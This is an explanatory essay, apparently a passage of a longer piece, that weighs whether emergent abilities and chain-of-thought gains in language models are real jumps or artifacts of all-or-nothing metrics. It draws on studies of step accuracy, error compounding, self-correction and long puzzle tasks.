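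Measuring the probabilities a model gives to different answers avoids some of these problems. OpenAI researchers did this in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), asking GPT-3 models of different sizes "What is 6 times 4?" The smallest models favored small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger ones gave extra weight to multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest gave 24 a high probability. Exact match would not detect the middle stage. Edit distance often wouldn't either, since 12 is a multiple of both numbers but has no digit in the right place.

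### Multiple choice and the BIG-Bench count

The formula for long answers can't explain sudden rises in scores on multiple-choice tests. The relevant metric there is the multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Suppose a question has two options, and four increasingly large models give the correct one probabilities of 0.45, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.55. Their grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Brier score is a continuous alternative. Here it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, so lower is better. It falls from 0.30 to 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20, with no jump when the probability passes 0.5.

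This accounts for a jump on a single question. The score on a whole test jumps only if, for many questions, the correct option overtakes the other options at about the same model size. If those sizes vary widely, the average rises gradually even under the all-or-nothing grade.

Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at which metrics produced the published claims of emergence. They reasoned that a real change in a model should show up under any reasonable metric, while an artifact should show up only under some. They used two methods to find emergent cases among BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics.

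An emergence score divides the range of a model family's results by the typical difference between neighboring model sizes. Results of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 45 get a score of 43, because the range is 43 and the typical difference is 1. Results of 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 get a score of 4. By this measure, at most five of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence.

The other method used the hand-assigned labels in Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. According to The Decoder's *Hidden abilities of large language models*, 67 of the 137 come from BIG-Bench. The labeled BIG-Bench cases involved only four metrics, and more than 92% of the cases fell under either multiple-choice grade or exact match.

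That figure is less decisive than it sounds because the paper doesn't report what share of all BIG-Bench results, emergent or not, use those two metrics. If most tasks use one of them as their main score, most emergent cases will fall under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and that the other metrics showed no emergence.

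They also warn that some apparent jumps may be flukes. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, a few combinations could look emergent by chance. (The paper puts the number of combinations at about a million, but those figures multiply to 88,000.)

The more direct test used LaMDA, whose outputs are available through BIG-Bench. The researchers picked tasks on which it showed emergence under the multiple-choice grade and rescored the same outputs with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared. This is better evidence than the count because only the metric changes.

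Wei and colleagues had already plotted three BIG-Bench tasks with written answers under several metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, and the sudden rises remained. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that these metrics are also sharp, meaning their scores can jump even when a model improves gradually.

A metric can give partial credit and still be discontinuous. BLEU compares runs of one, two, three and four words with a reference text and takes the geometric mean of the four match rates, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. A three-word answer identical to the reference can score zero because it contains no run of four words. In simulations, ROUGE-L-Sum also fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only from 5% to 10%. However, Wei and colleagues also saw a bend in the cross-entropy loss at the scale where scores on three tasks began to rise sharply, so jumps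 under continuous metrics remain possible.

### Producing a jump on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities in vision models, so they tried to create some by changing the metric. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on CIFAR100, a standard collection of small photographs. As the networks grew, the average squared error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly. They then scored each network by the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For certain cutoffs, this score stayed low and then rose sharply as the networks grew.

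They also trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily with model size. When the researchers gave credit only for classifying every character in a short sequence correctly, the models seemed to show an emergent ability. A convolutional network, an older design for images, showed the same effect on handwritten digits.

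In the AIhub interview, Miranda describes this as the reverse of the language experiments, where the team removed the jump by replacing a harsh metric with a softer one. Here they created a jump by replacing a soft metric with a harsher one. Together the experiments show that the choice of metric alone can produce the pattern, but they can't show that it did so in every case from 2022, particularly since the researchers picked the cutoffs that gave the effect they were looking for.

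### Where the simple model breaks down

Schaeffer and colleagues state in a footnote that the independence assumption "is not true", but they keep it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. The calculation doesn't need this assumption for a single question, because the probability of a whole answer is always the product of its token probabilities. Simplifying that product to $p^L$ requires the probabilities to be the same for every token and every question.

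Accuracy varies from digit to digit within an answer. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) measured accuracy at each position when Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B multiplied numbers. The models got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time, but their accuracy on the middle digits dropped to about 10%, especially for longer numbers.

A metric that averages over digits can make a sudden improvement in one of them look modest. For example, the digits of a five-digit answer might be right with probabilities of 0.95, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.95, each computed given that the earlier digits are right. The average is 0.6, and $0.6^5$ is about 8%, but the true chance of a perfect answer is only 2.3%. If the middle digit alone went from 0.1 to 0.9, exact match would rise ninefold to 20%, while average digit accuracy would rise only from 0.6 to 0.76.

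Questions also differ in difficulty. If a model gets every digit right on half the questions and 40% of digits right on the other half, its average digit accuracy is 70%. The formula then predicts an exact-match score of 17%, but the model would score just over 50%.

The paper's conclusions became more cautious between versions. In a preprint from May 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The version published that December calls it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". It also says it does not claim that large language models cannot have emergent abilities, and it allows that some may appear abruptly for other reasons. The researchers could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which supplied a large part of the original evidence. They add that the best metric may depend on what people want from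 a model. For example, a sum with four of its five digits correct is of little use to someone who needs the right answer.

Publicity about the paper was bolder than the paper itself. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) quotes Schaeffer as saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". That is a claim about forecasting, but the experiments mostly rescored existing models. The computer scientist Tianshi Li pointed out in Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when.

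The arithmetic experiments also tested only direct answers. Each problem had one correct answer string, a short number, and the models wrote no intermediate steps. A free-form chain of thought can run to hundreds of tokens, and there are many ways to word a correct one, so it is not obvious how to define $L$ or the edit distance for it.

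## Does the metric explanation reach chain of thought?

Since Schaeffer and colleagues never tested models that write out intermediate steps, the case for extending their explanation to chain of thought rests mostly on argument, and so does much of the case against it. The case against comes from three texts:

1. For many tasks, only an exactly correct answer is any use. A sharp rise in exact answers therefore matters even if a gentler metric rises smoothly. Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a 2023 blog post, made this argument. He is the lead author of both the 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities and the chain-of-thought paper.
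2. All-or-nothing scoring of the final answer can't explain why the steps leading up to it suddenly became good. Wei and colleagues made this point in the catalogue.
3. Writing steps hurts small models and helps large ones, which points to a qualitative change in the model. This also comes from Wei's post.
4. People often can't split a real task into simpler, predictable parts before they have solved it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued this in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023).

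Together these are meant to show that chain of thought is a real emergent ability, whatever metric people use.

### Exact answers and hurdles

Wei gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23, which is 38. A reply of 37 is closer than −2.591, but he sees little point in giving it partial credit, and any rule for how much to give would be arbitrary. He adds that researchers work to raise whatever score a benchmark reports, so the score should reflect what people want from the model.

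This is good advice about benchmarks, but it doesn't explain how the ability arose. Barak gives the analogy of an athlete learning to jump over a 1-meter hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually, but the share of attempts that clear the hurdle rises sharply. Suppose the average jump improves by 1 centimeter a week, and single jumps vary around the average with a standard deviation of 5 centimeters. The athlete then clears the hurdle 2% of the time when the average is 90 centimeters, half the time at 100, and 98% at 110. Almost the whole change happens within 20 weeks, even if the training has gone on for years.

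A judge has good reason to count only cleared hurdles, but a coach who wants to know whether anything unusual happened in those 20 weeks should measure height, and would find that nothing did. Wei's argument shows that the exact-match curve matters, but the metric explanation can still account for the curve's shape.

### Two smooth curves can cross

According to Wei, the crossover occurs because small models confuse themselves and can't sustain long chains, while larger models reason more reliably. But a gradual improvement in reliability is enough to produce a crossover.

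In a hypothetical example, four models of increasing size solve problems that need four steps each. A model's step accuracy is the probability that it gets a step right, given that it got all the earlier steps right, and is the same for every step. The probability that the whole chain is right is therefore step accuracy to the fourth power. Direct answering also improves with size, but slowly.

| | Smallest model | Second | Third | Largest |
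|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step accuracy | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Whole chain right | 3% | 13% | 41% | 66% |
| Direct answer right | 4% | 8% | 14% | 18% |
| Gain from writing steps (points) | −1 | +5 | +27 | +48 |

Chain of thought lowers the smallest model's score and more than triples the largest model's, but the table shows no sudden jump. Smooth curves drawn through these points cross where step accuracy is about 0.5. If the gain from chain of thought changes continuously with model size, and is negative for one model and positive for a larger one, it must be zero at some size in between, which is where the curves cross.

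PaLM's scores on GSM8K look much like this. If every GSM8K problem took four equally hard steps, its chain-of-thought scores of 4%, 30% and 57% would correspond to step accuracies of 0.45, 0.74 and 0.87. This calculation shows only that a crossover like PaLM's doesn't require a jump in step accuracy. It isn't evidence that PaLM's steps improved smoothly, because it assumes a formula that nobody has checked for PaLM.

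The toy model also explains why the crossover depends on the task. With two steps instead of four and the same direct scores, the smallest model would get 16% of chains right, and chains would help at every size. With eight steps, chains would help only from the third model up. Similarly, in 2022 the 8-billion-parameter PaLM did better with chains on the easier MultiArith problems but worse on GSM8K.

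Wei also points to tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply, and he doubts that a different metric would make such a curve smooth. He has a point, because exact match rises whenever the accuracy of each part rises, so it can't turn steady improvement into a decline. But the gain from chain of thought is a difference between two scores, and that difference can fall while both scores rise. If the table included a still smaller model, with a step accuracy of 0.2 and 1% of direct answers right, its gain would be −0.8 points. The gains of the next two larger models are −1.4 and 5 points.

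Crossovers also appear for techniques that don't involve a chain of reasoning. The 2022 catalogue lists instruction finetuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. This hurt models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped at around 100 billion. However, another team soon got similar behavior from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. The catalogue also reports that explanations placed after the answers in a prompt began to help only in the 280-billion-parameter Gopher.

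Writing out steps can also go from harmful to helpful when the task changes. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) treats reasoning as a path through a tree of choices. Its theory predicts that writing steps does harm when each choice has few options and helps when each has many, and tests on synthetic problems confirmed this. The crossover is good evidence that writing steps and answering directly are different procedures with different failure rates, but not that either one improves discontinuously.

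### Did the steps get better suddenly?

A sharp rise in step accuracy would be a real jump. If the four models had step accuracies of 0.40, 0.42, 0.88 and 0.90, they would get 3%, 3%, 60% and 66% of chains right, with a jump between the second and third. But the smallest and largest models would score 3% and 66%, the same as in the smooth case, so testing only those two could not distinguish the cases. Researchers have to grade individual steps in models of many sizes to tell them apart.

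Wei and colleagues wrote that the jump in final answers "does not explain why the quality of intermediate steps suddenly emerges to above random". They are right that scoring an answer can't improve the steps before it. But they assume that the steps improved suddenly, which neither 2022 paper measured. The catalogue's alternative metrics all scored final answers. For the chain-of-thought paper, Wei and colleagues analyzed chains only from the largest LaMDA and the two larger PaLM models, and gave just a general impression of what small models wrote.

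It's also unclear what "above random" would mean for a reasoning step. Chance is 20% on a multiple-choice question with five options, but a step is a free-form sentence, with no list of options to guess from.

The chain-of-thought paper does contain one experiment that varies both model size and the number of steps. In the last-letter task, the prompt gave examples with two names, and the test then asked for two, three or four:

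| PaLM with chains | 2 names | 3 names | 4 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 18% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 62 billion | 85% | 60% | 13% |
| 540 billion | 99% | 95% | 63% |

The 62-billion-parameter model got 85% of two-name chains right, so each step must have been right at least 85% of the time. If added steps were equally accurate, it would get at least 72% of three-name chains and at least 61% of four-name chains right. It scored 60% and 13%. Even on such a simple task, steps got less accurate as the chains grew longer than the examples. This counts against using one step accuracy for chains of every length. It doesn't show whether accuracy at a given length rises suddenly as models get larger, because the three models differ so much in size.

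In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) graded the individual steps of a model's reasoning. They gave GPT-3 models short logic problems, many with invented words so that the models couldn't rely on memory. In a version with real words, the model is told that Fae is a cat, that cats are carnivores and that carnivores are not herbivorous, and has to say whether Fae is not herbivorous. A program translated every sentence of the model's chain of thought into formal logic and checked whether it followed from what came before.

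Invalid steps became rarer as the models grew, and the share of correct proofs rose considerably from 350 million to 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. But only one model, the newest of three versions of the largest GPT-3, did better than chance. This looks like gradual progress behind a sudden success, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. However, the two older versions were presumably the same size as the newest, so size can't explain why it alone succeeded, and Saparov and He could not find the cause.

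They also found that valid steps did not guarantee a correct answer. On five-step problems with invented words, about 93% of the best model's steps were valid, yet its accuracy fell to chance when the problem listed the facts in the reverse of the order needed. Its most common first mistake was a valid step that didn't help answer the question, such as concluding that Fae is a mammal when the question was whether Fae is herbivorous. It sometimes recovered after such a step. A metric that checks only whether each step is valid would miss the model's main weakness, which was choosing the next step.

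In their catalogue, Wei and colleagues suggested building a synthetic task out of several sub-tasks and measuring how each one improves with scale. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, ran a similar experiment. The model gets four letters in four numbered boxes and a list of swaps. It has to write the contents of all the boxes after every swap, so a program can check each line. There are 24 possible arrangements, so a random guess is right 4% of the time.

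These are the results for the Qwen3 base models and for the same models after further training. The first two rows give the share of chains in which every step up to a chosen point was correct.

| Parameters | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps all right, base model | 22% | 53% | 97% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Steps all right, further trained | 23% | 93% | 96% | 89% | 99.9% |
| Final answer right after 24 swaps, further trained | 3% | 45% | 85% | 69% | 99.7% |

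Without written steps, models of all tested sizes scored at chance on every problem with four or more swaps. With steps, they went from failing to mostly succeeding between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. This rise is steep, but the scores are all-or-nothing, since one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. If all 24 steps are equally hard, a model that gets 45% of the final answers right has a step accuracy of 96.7%, given correct earlier steps, and one that gets 85% right has a step accuracy of 99.3%. A small improvement in step accuracy can therefore nearly double the score.

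Training also matters here, as well as size. At 1.7 billion parameters, further training alone raised the share of correct runs from 53% to 93%. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model got 3% of runs right late in pretraining. Its released version, trained on more text and with an extra stage heavy in mathematics, got 20% right.

For the Llama 3 models, Xin found a more even rise with size, from 15% of runs at 1 billion parameters to 54% at 3 billion and 85% at 8 billion. The Qwen3 results are less clear because the biggest change comes between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the family has no model in between. A smooth curve fits the ten Qwen3 models fairly well ($R^2 = 0.90$), but it would also fit fairly well if there were a jump in that gap. So the best available measurement is compatible with gradual improvement but does not rule out a sudden one.

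These results overturn Wei's 2023 intuition that small models can't produce extended chains, since a 4-billion-parameter model produces one when it tracks 24 swaps. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reports that most of sixteen open models, many of them small, could still follow a sequence of 128 simple deductions. But some of those models were expected to answer briefly, so not all of the results concern written chains. Larger reasoning models still have an advantage, but it can be modest. In *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026), the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 beat the 8-billion version by 6.4% on average across tests in mathematics, science and programming.

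### Splitting a task before and after solving it

Barak accepts the mathematics of the metric explanation. He compares a chain of thought to tossing many coins that must all come up heads. With 20 coins, the chance of success is 1% if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, 12% at 90%, 36% at 95% and 82% at 99%. A long chain needs every step to be right, because a single mistake can send the model completely off track. Barak therefore attributes the sharp rise to the nature of reasoning tasks, and thinks a gentler metric would not remove it.

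The best reply from the metric side is to apply the same reasoning to whole chains. People often object that the steps of a coherent argument depend on one another, so nobody can multiply their accuracies together. But a chain $c$ is a text like any other, and each token probability in the product already takes the earlier tokens into account. Dependence is built in. There are also many acceptable ways to write a solution, and their probabilities simply add up. If the model samples its text at random, then

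$$P(\text{correct answer})=\sum_{c\,\in\,C}\;\prod_{i=1}^{|c|}P(c_i\mid \text{question},\,c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})$$

where $C$ is the set of all chains, up to some maximum length, that end in the correct answer. Sums and products of smooth quantities are smooth. So if the token probabilities change smoothly with scale, the probability of a correct answer does too, however long and coherent the chains are. It may still rise very steeply.

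This reply assumes that the token probabilities change smoothly, which is what's in dispute. It also doesn't quite apply to the 2022 experiments, which used greedy decoding instead of random sampling. With greedy decoding, the whole chain can change at once when the right opening for a solution becomes slightly more probable than a wrong one. As with multiple choice, that could make success on a single question abrupt without making the test average jump.

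Compounding over many steps doesn't explain all emergence either. If it did, most emergent tasks should be multi-step. Wei and colleagues sorted BIG-Bench tasks by topic and found the highest shares of emergent tasks in analogical reasoning, word meanings, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares. On many multi-step tasks, every model still performed at chance. Compounding predicts this for models that are too weak, so the count doesn't refute the explanation. Most topics also had fewer than twenty tasks. Even so, many of the other emergent tasks must have a different cause.

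The reply also does little to answer Barak's point about prediction. He describes an experiment he ran with five colleagues on learning parities. The network receives a string of bits and must determine whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd, without being given those positions. During training, the error rate and the loss both dropped abruptly, but the network's weights on the relevant positions had been growing more gradually. These weights provided a smooth measure of progress, but to use it, the researchers had to know the relevant positions, which are the solution to the task.

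How serious this is depends on the task. For box swaps, anyone can list the steps in advance. For school word problems, people can write out good solutions, but a model may use different steps. For an open research problem, nobody knows the steps in advance. For example, before an AI found a new algorithm for 3-SAT in October 2026, no one could have graded smaller models on the steps that led to it.

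Even where a list of steps exists, it may change as models grow. According to *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, the best chain length decreases as models become more capable. Saparov and He saw their best model skip steps, especially when it could draw on real-world knowledge. If a larger model does in one step what a smaller one does in three, their step accuracies measure different things. Xin avoided this problem by making every model write in the same format, which is much harder to do for open-ended reasoning.

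Wei's claim is more about unpredictability than about jumps. He grants that the curve might look smooth if researchers could test enough closely spaced model sizes, but he objects that they can't predict the rise from the flat scores of small models. By contrast, GPT-4's loss on some tests was predictable from models with roughly a thousandth of its compute. Wei says that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it let people forecast exact match, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown smooth curves for models that already existed, which doesn't establish that those curves could forecast the exact-match scores of new models.

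Long chains also make forecasting harder, even for someone who knows all the steps. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to get each step right 90% of the time when the earlier steps are correct, but could be off by 3 percentage points either way. On four-step problems, the predicted score is 66%, and the true score could be between 57% and 75%. On twenty-step problems, the predicted score is 12%, and the true score could be between 6% and 23%.

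## Are the steps of a chain independent of one another?

The steps of a chain of thought usually depend on one another. For example, a model that misreads a question tends to get several steps wrong together. Multiplying step accuracies is still correct if each accuracy is measured given that all the earlier steps are correct. But because the steps are dependent, we can't predict the success of a long chain from tests of single steps.

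### What the product requires

Let $C_i$ mean that step $i$ is correct. For any chain of $n$ steps,

$$P(C_1,\dots,C_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(C_i\mid C_1,\dots,C_{i-1})$$

The probability that every step in a chain is correct is the product of each step's accuracy given that all earlier steps were correct. This is the chain rule of probability, which also gives the probability of a text from its tokens. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the rule in a proof about multi-step tasks in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* and point out that it doesn't require the steps to be independent.

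Suppose a problem has two steps, and a model gets each of them right in 80% of its chains. If the steps are independent, it gets both right in 64% of chains. If the model either understands the problem and gets both steps right or misunderstands it and gets both wrong, it gets both right in 80% of chains. In each case, the chance of getting both right is 0.8 times the chance of getting the second step right given that the first is right. That conditional chance is 0.8 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the two 80% figures alone aren't enough to calculate how often both steps are right.

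So dependence between steps alone can't turn smooth progress into a jump, because the share of flawless chains of a given length can jump only if at least one factor does.

Tests of isolated steps do not measure how well a model performs those steps within a chain, because they give it a correct starting point and ask for one step, whereas a model partway through a chain also has all its earlier text in its context. In 2026, Liu and colleagues paired unrelated problems from a mathematics benchmark and gave them to four DeepSeek models. The models solved the second problem in at least one attempt 36.2% of the time without any material from the first, and 57.2% of the time when the prompt included an answer to the first, although that answer was of no mathematical use. The prompts also differed in their instructions, which may account for the gain, but in either case changing the text around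 the same problems raised the solve rate by 21 percentage points.

The product also leaves out some correct answers. In the example about library books, a reference solution might subtract first (72 − 25 = 47, then 47 + 9 = 56), but a model could also add first (72 + 9 = 81, then 81 − 25 = 56). If a model completes the first route 50% of the time and the second 30% of the time, it is right 80% of the time, but the product along the reference route is 50%. The product also leaves out chains in which the model makes a mistake, such as 72 − 25 = 57, and then corrects it. If a flawless chain always leads to the right answer, the product is a minimum for the chance of a right answer, and the true chance may be far higher.

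### How far a small error rate reaches

In September 2025, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked how long a task a model can finish before it makes a mistake. They started from a simple case, in which step accuracy $p$ stays constant and the model never repairs an error. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then $p^n$, and it falls to a chosen level $s$ after

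$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. For even odds ($s=0.5$), this gives 69 steps at $p=0.99$ and 693 steps at $p=0.999$. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points makes the feasible task ten times longer. On a benchmark of single steps, it would hardly show. On a benchmark of 200-step tasks, it would raise the score from 13% to 82%.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that the length of software tasks that leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months. By the formula, each doubling only requires the error rate per step to halve, for example from 1% to 0.5% and then to 0.25%. Step accuracy would improve by less with each doubling, even as task length kept growing exponentially.

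Sinha and colleagues then tested whether step accuracy stays constant. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total, which required no planning. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and had to give each total directly.

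All but the two 4-billion-parameter models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Its accuracy per turn when it had made no earlier mistakes must therefore have averaged less than about 95.5%. At a constant 99%, 86% of its runs would still have been flawless. The task may explain part of the drop, because the total starts at zero and the first turn needs only a look-up. Larger models lasted considerably more turns than smaller ones that had also started out nearly perfect, so a test of only the first turn would have missed most of the benefit of scale.

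Accuracy on individual turns kept falling as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. Their measure therefore includes turns that follow earlier errors as well as turns that don't, so multiplying it over the turns would not give the product above.

To find out what caused the decline, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect, but the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. The more errors the researchers inserted, the more new errors every model made, including the largest. They call this self-conditioning and suggest that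 it comes from pretraining, which teaches a model to continue a text consistently with what came before.

Self-conditioning does not change how often a model produces a flawless chain, because such a chain contains no earlier errors. After an error, it makes recovery less likely.

Qwen3 models that wrote out their thinking before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have prevented it by rewarding them for correct results instead of likely continuations. Another possible reason is that the set-up removed their thinking from earlier turns, and they didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped the other models, so the second reason probably explains at least part of the result.

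Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not handle more than six words at once. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Grok 4 could add 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If all additions were equally hard and no model repaired a mistake, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 additions and Gemini's about one in 540. But a sum can be split into groups and added in any order, so this task is less sequential than most reasoning.

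### Errors that follow errors

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measured dependence between consecutive steps directly. In its main task, a model had to rearrange a list into a target order by swapping neighboring items, writing out the list after each swap. In one example, a model swapped the second and third items of 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 and wrote 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 instead of 1, 4, 3, 2, 5. Across the chains examined, the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an error.

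That is nearly a threefold difference, but it has little effect on the number of flawless chains. If the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was correct, the two rates imply an average error rate of 3.3%. If the steps were independent, this average would mean that 51% of 20-step chains contain no error. The correct calculation uses only the rate after a correct step and gives 53%, which is slightly higher because the errors are clustered in fewer chains.

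A larger effect comes from steps getting harder as a chain goes on. For GPT-4o, Guo and colleagues fitted an error rate of $0.02+0.001d$ at step $d$. Adding up these rates over a chain gives, approximately,

$$P(\text{no error in } d \text{ steps})\approx e^{-0.02d-0.0005d^2}$$

The chance of a flawless chain falls to one half at about 22 steps, where the error rate has reached 4.2%. At a constant error rate of 2%, it would take about 35 steps. A forecaster who measured only the first few steps would therefore overestimate the feasible length by more than 50%.

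The fit is less certain than this arithmetic. Guo and colleagues estimated both numbers from how overall scores fell on harder problems, not from the error rate at each position when everything before it was correct. The harder problems had longer lists as well as more swaps, and the models had to find the swaps themselves. A limit of 8,192 tokens may also have cut off some of the longest chains.

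Across their twelve models from 2024 and 2025, accuracy on this task fell to 50% at between 19 and 31 swaps. The 8-billion-parameter Llama reached that point at 20 swaps and the 70-billion-parameter Llama at 28. Guo and colleagues suspect a limit in the architecture, partly because finetuning the smaller Llama on 5,000 perfect solutions added less than one point on problems needing more than 20 swaps, though that test used one small model and little data. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 that tracked 24 box swaps with 99.7% accuracy had an easier task, with only four items and the swaps given in advance, but its result shows that there is no general barrier at 20 or 30 steps.

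### What repair changes

Everything so far treats the first error as final. Suppose instead that a model on the right track has a 2% chance of going wrong at each step, and a model on the wrong track has a 20% chance of getting back. If $a_n$ is the chance of being on track after $n$ steps, then

$$a_{n+1}=0.98\,a_n+0.20\,(1-a_n)$$

This settles where losses and recoveries balance, at $0.20/(0.20+0.02)$, or about 91%.

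| Steps | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track, no repair | 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 13% |
| On track, with repair | 98% | 94% | 92% | 91% | 91% |

With or without repair, only 13% of the 100-step chains are free of errors. With repair, about 85% of the successful chains contain at least one error that the model later corrected, and the product of step accuracies leaves out all of these chains.

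Small changes in the repair rate can also have large effects. With the same 2% error rate, a 1% chance of repair per step raises success on 100-step problems from 13% to 37%, and a 5% chance raises it to 71%. If a model gradually learned to check its work, its scores would rise steeply even if it made just as many mistakes. That would arguably be a change of process, but a gradual one.

The success of long outputs would be hard to explain without something like repair of earlier mistakes. A Claude model wrote 14 million tokens in finding its 3-SAT algorithm in October 2026. If it had made one fatal mistake per 100,000 tokens on average, its chance of success would have been about $e^{-140}$. However, much of that output may have been abandoned attempts, in which mistakes do no lasting harm.

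The 20% in the example is an illustration, and measured repair rates vary widely. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (January 2026), Li asked three models to check their own wrong solutions to harder GSM8K problems. Claude 3 Haiku corrected 29% of them, GPT-3.5 27% and DeepSeek-Chat 17%. With up to three rounds of checking, the figures rose to 61%, 68% and 20%. DeepSeek-Chat was by far the most accurate to begin with, and Li suggests that stronger models make deeper errors, but its rates are based on only 30 wrong solutions. The test left out correct solutions, so it doesn't show how often checking would turn a right answer wrong.

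Repair also seems to depend on where the error occurs. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) inserted mistakes into correct chains and let a model continue. Late mistakes led to a wrong answer more often than early ones. They attribute this to the model becoming committed to its line of reasoning, but the simple repair model predicts the same pattern. With a 20% chance of recovery per step, a model has an 89% chance of recovering within ten steps but only a 36% chance within two. An early mistake may also be harmless because the answer never depended on that step.

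Repeated attempts to correct an error are not independent either. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that made a mistake adding 59 to 11,250 repeated it every time it checked. More checking may not help if a model consistently makes the same error.

### The collapse on Apple's puzzles

The best-known argument over long chains began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles. The researchers made each puzzle harder by adding pieces and used a program to check every move. On the easiest versions, models without written thinking did as well as reasoning models or better. On moderately hard ones, reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model.

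One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. A constant step accuracy of 99% with no repair would give the following results:

| Disks | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
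|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 |
| Flawless solutions | 73% | 53% | 28% | 8% | 0.6% | 0.003% |

A chart of these scores against the number of disks would also show a collapse, although the model makes mistakes at the same rate throughout. The models in Apple's test began to fail at seven or eight disks, which is about where the scores in this table collapse.

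Other details don't fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11, typically after about four moves. Compounding errors can't explain failure on such a short solution unless the individual steps are very unreliable. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of the larger river-crossing puzzles in training.

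They also found that reasoning models wrote less thinking as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, although the models had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included a complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a basic limitation in following logical steps. Sinha and colleagues argued that the models must have known the right plan, since they followed it for many moves before making a mistake in carrying it out. Both groups attribute much of the failure to execution, and they disagree largely over whether that counts as a failure to reason.

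*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human co-author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the test was flawed because it did not separate reasoning from the ability to write out very long answers. This objection has some force for the largest puzzles. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, which would exceed the 64,000-token limit even at two tokens per move. Apple also instructed the models to write complete lists of moves while exploring solutions, which used up tokens faster.

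Apple later removed the Tower of Hanoi results above twelve disks. But the output limit doesn't explain the collapse at seven or eight. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models could have reached the limit. Shojaee and colleagues also reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable token, and it solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% when it sampled at random. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out compounding, because a model that always chooses the most probable token can still make mistakes.

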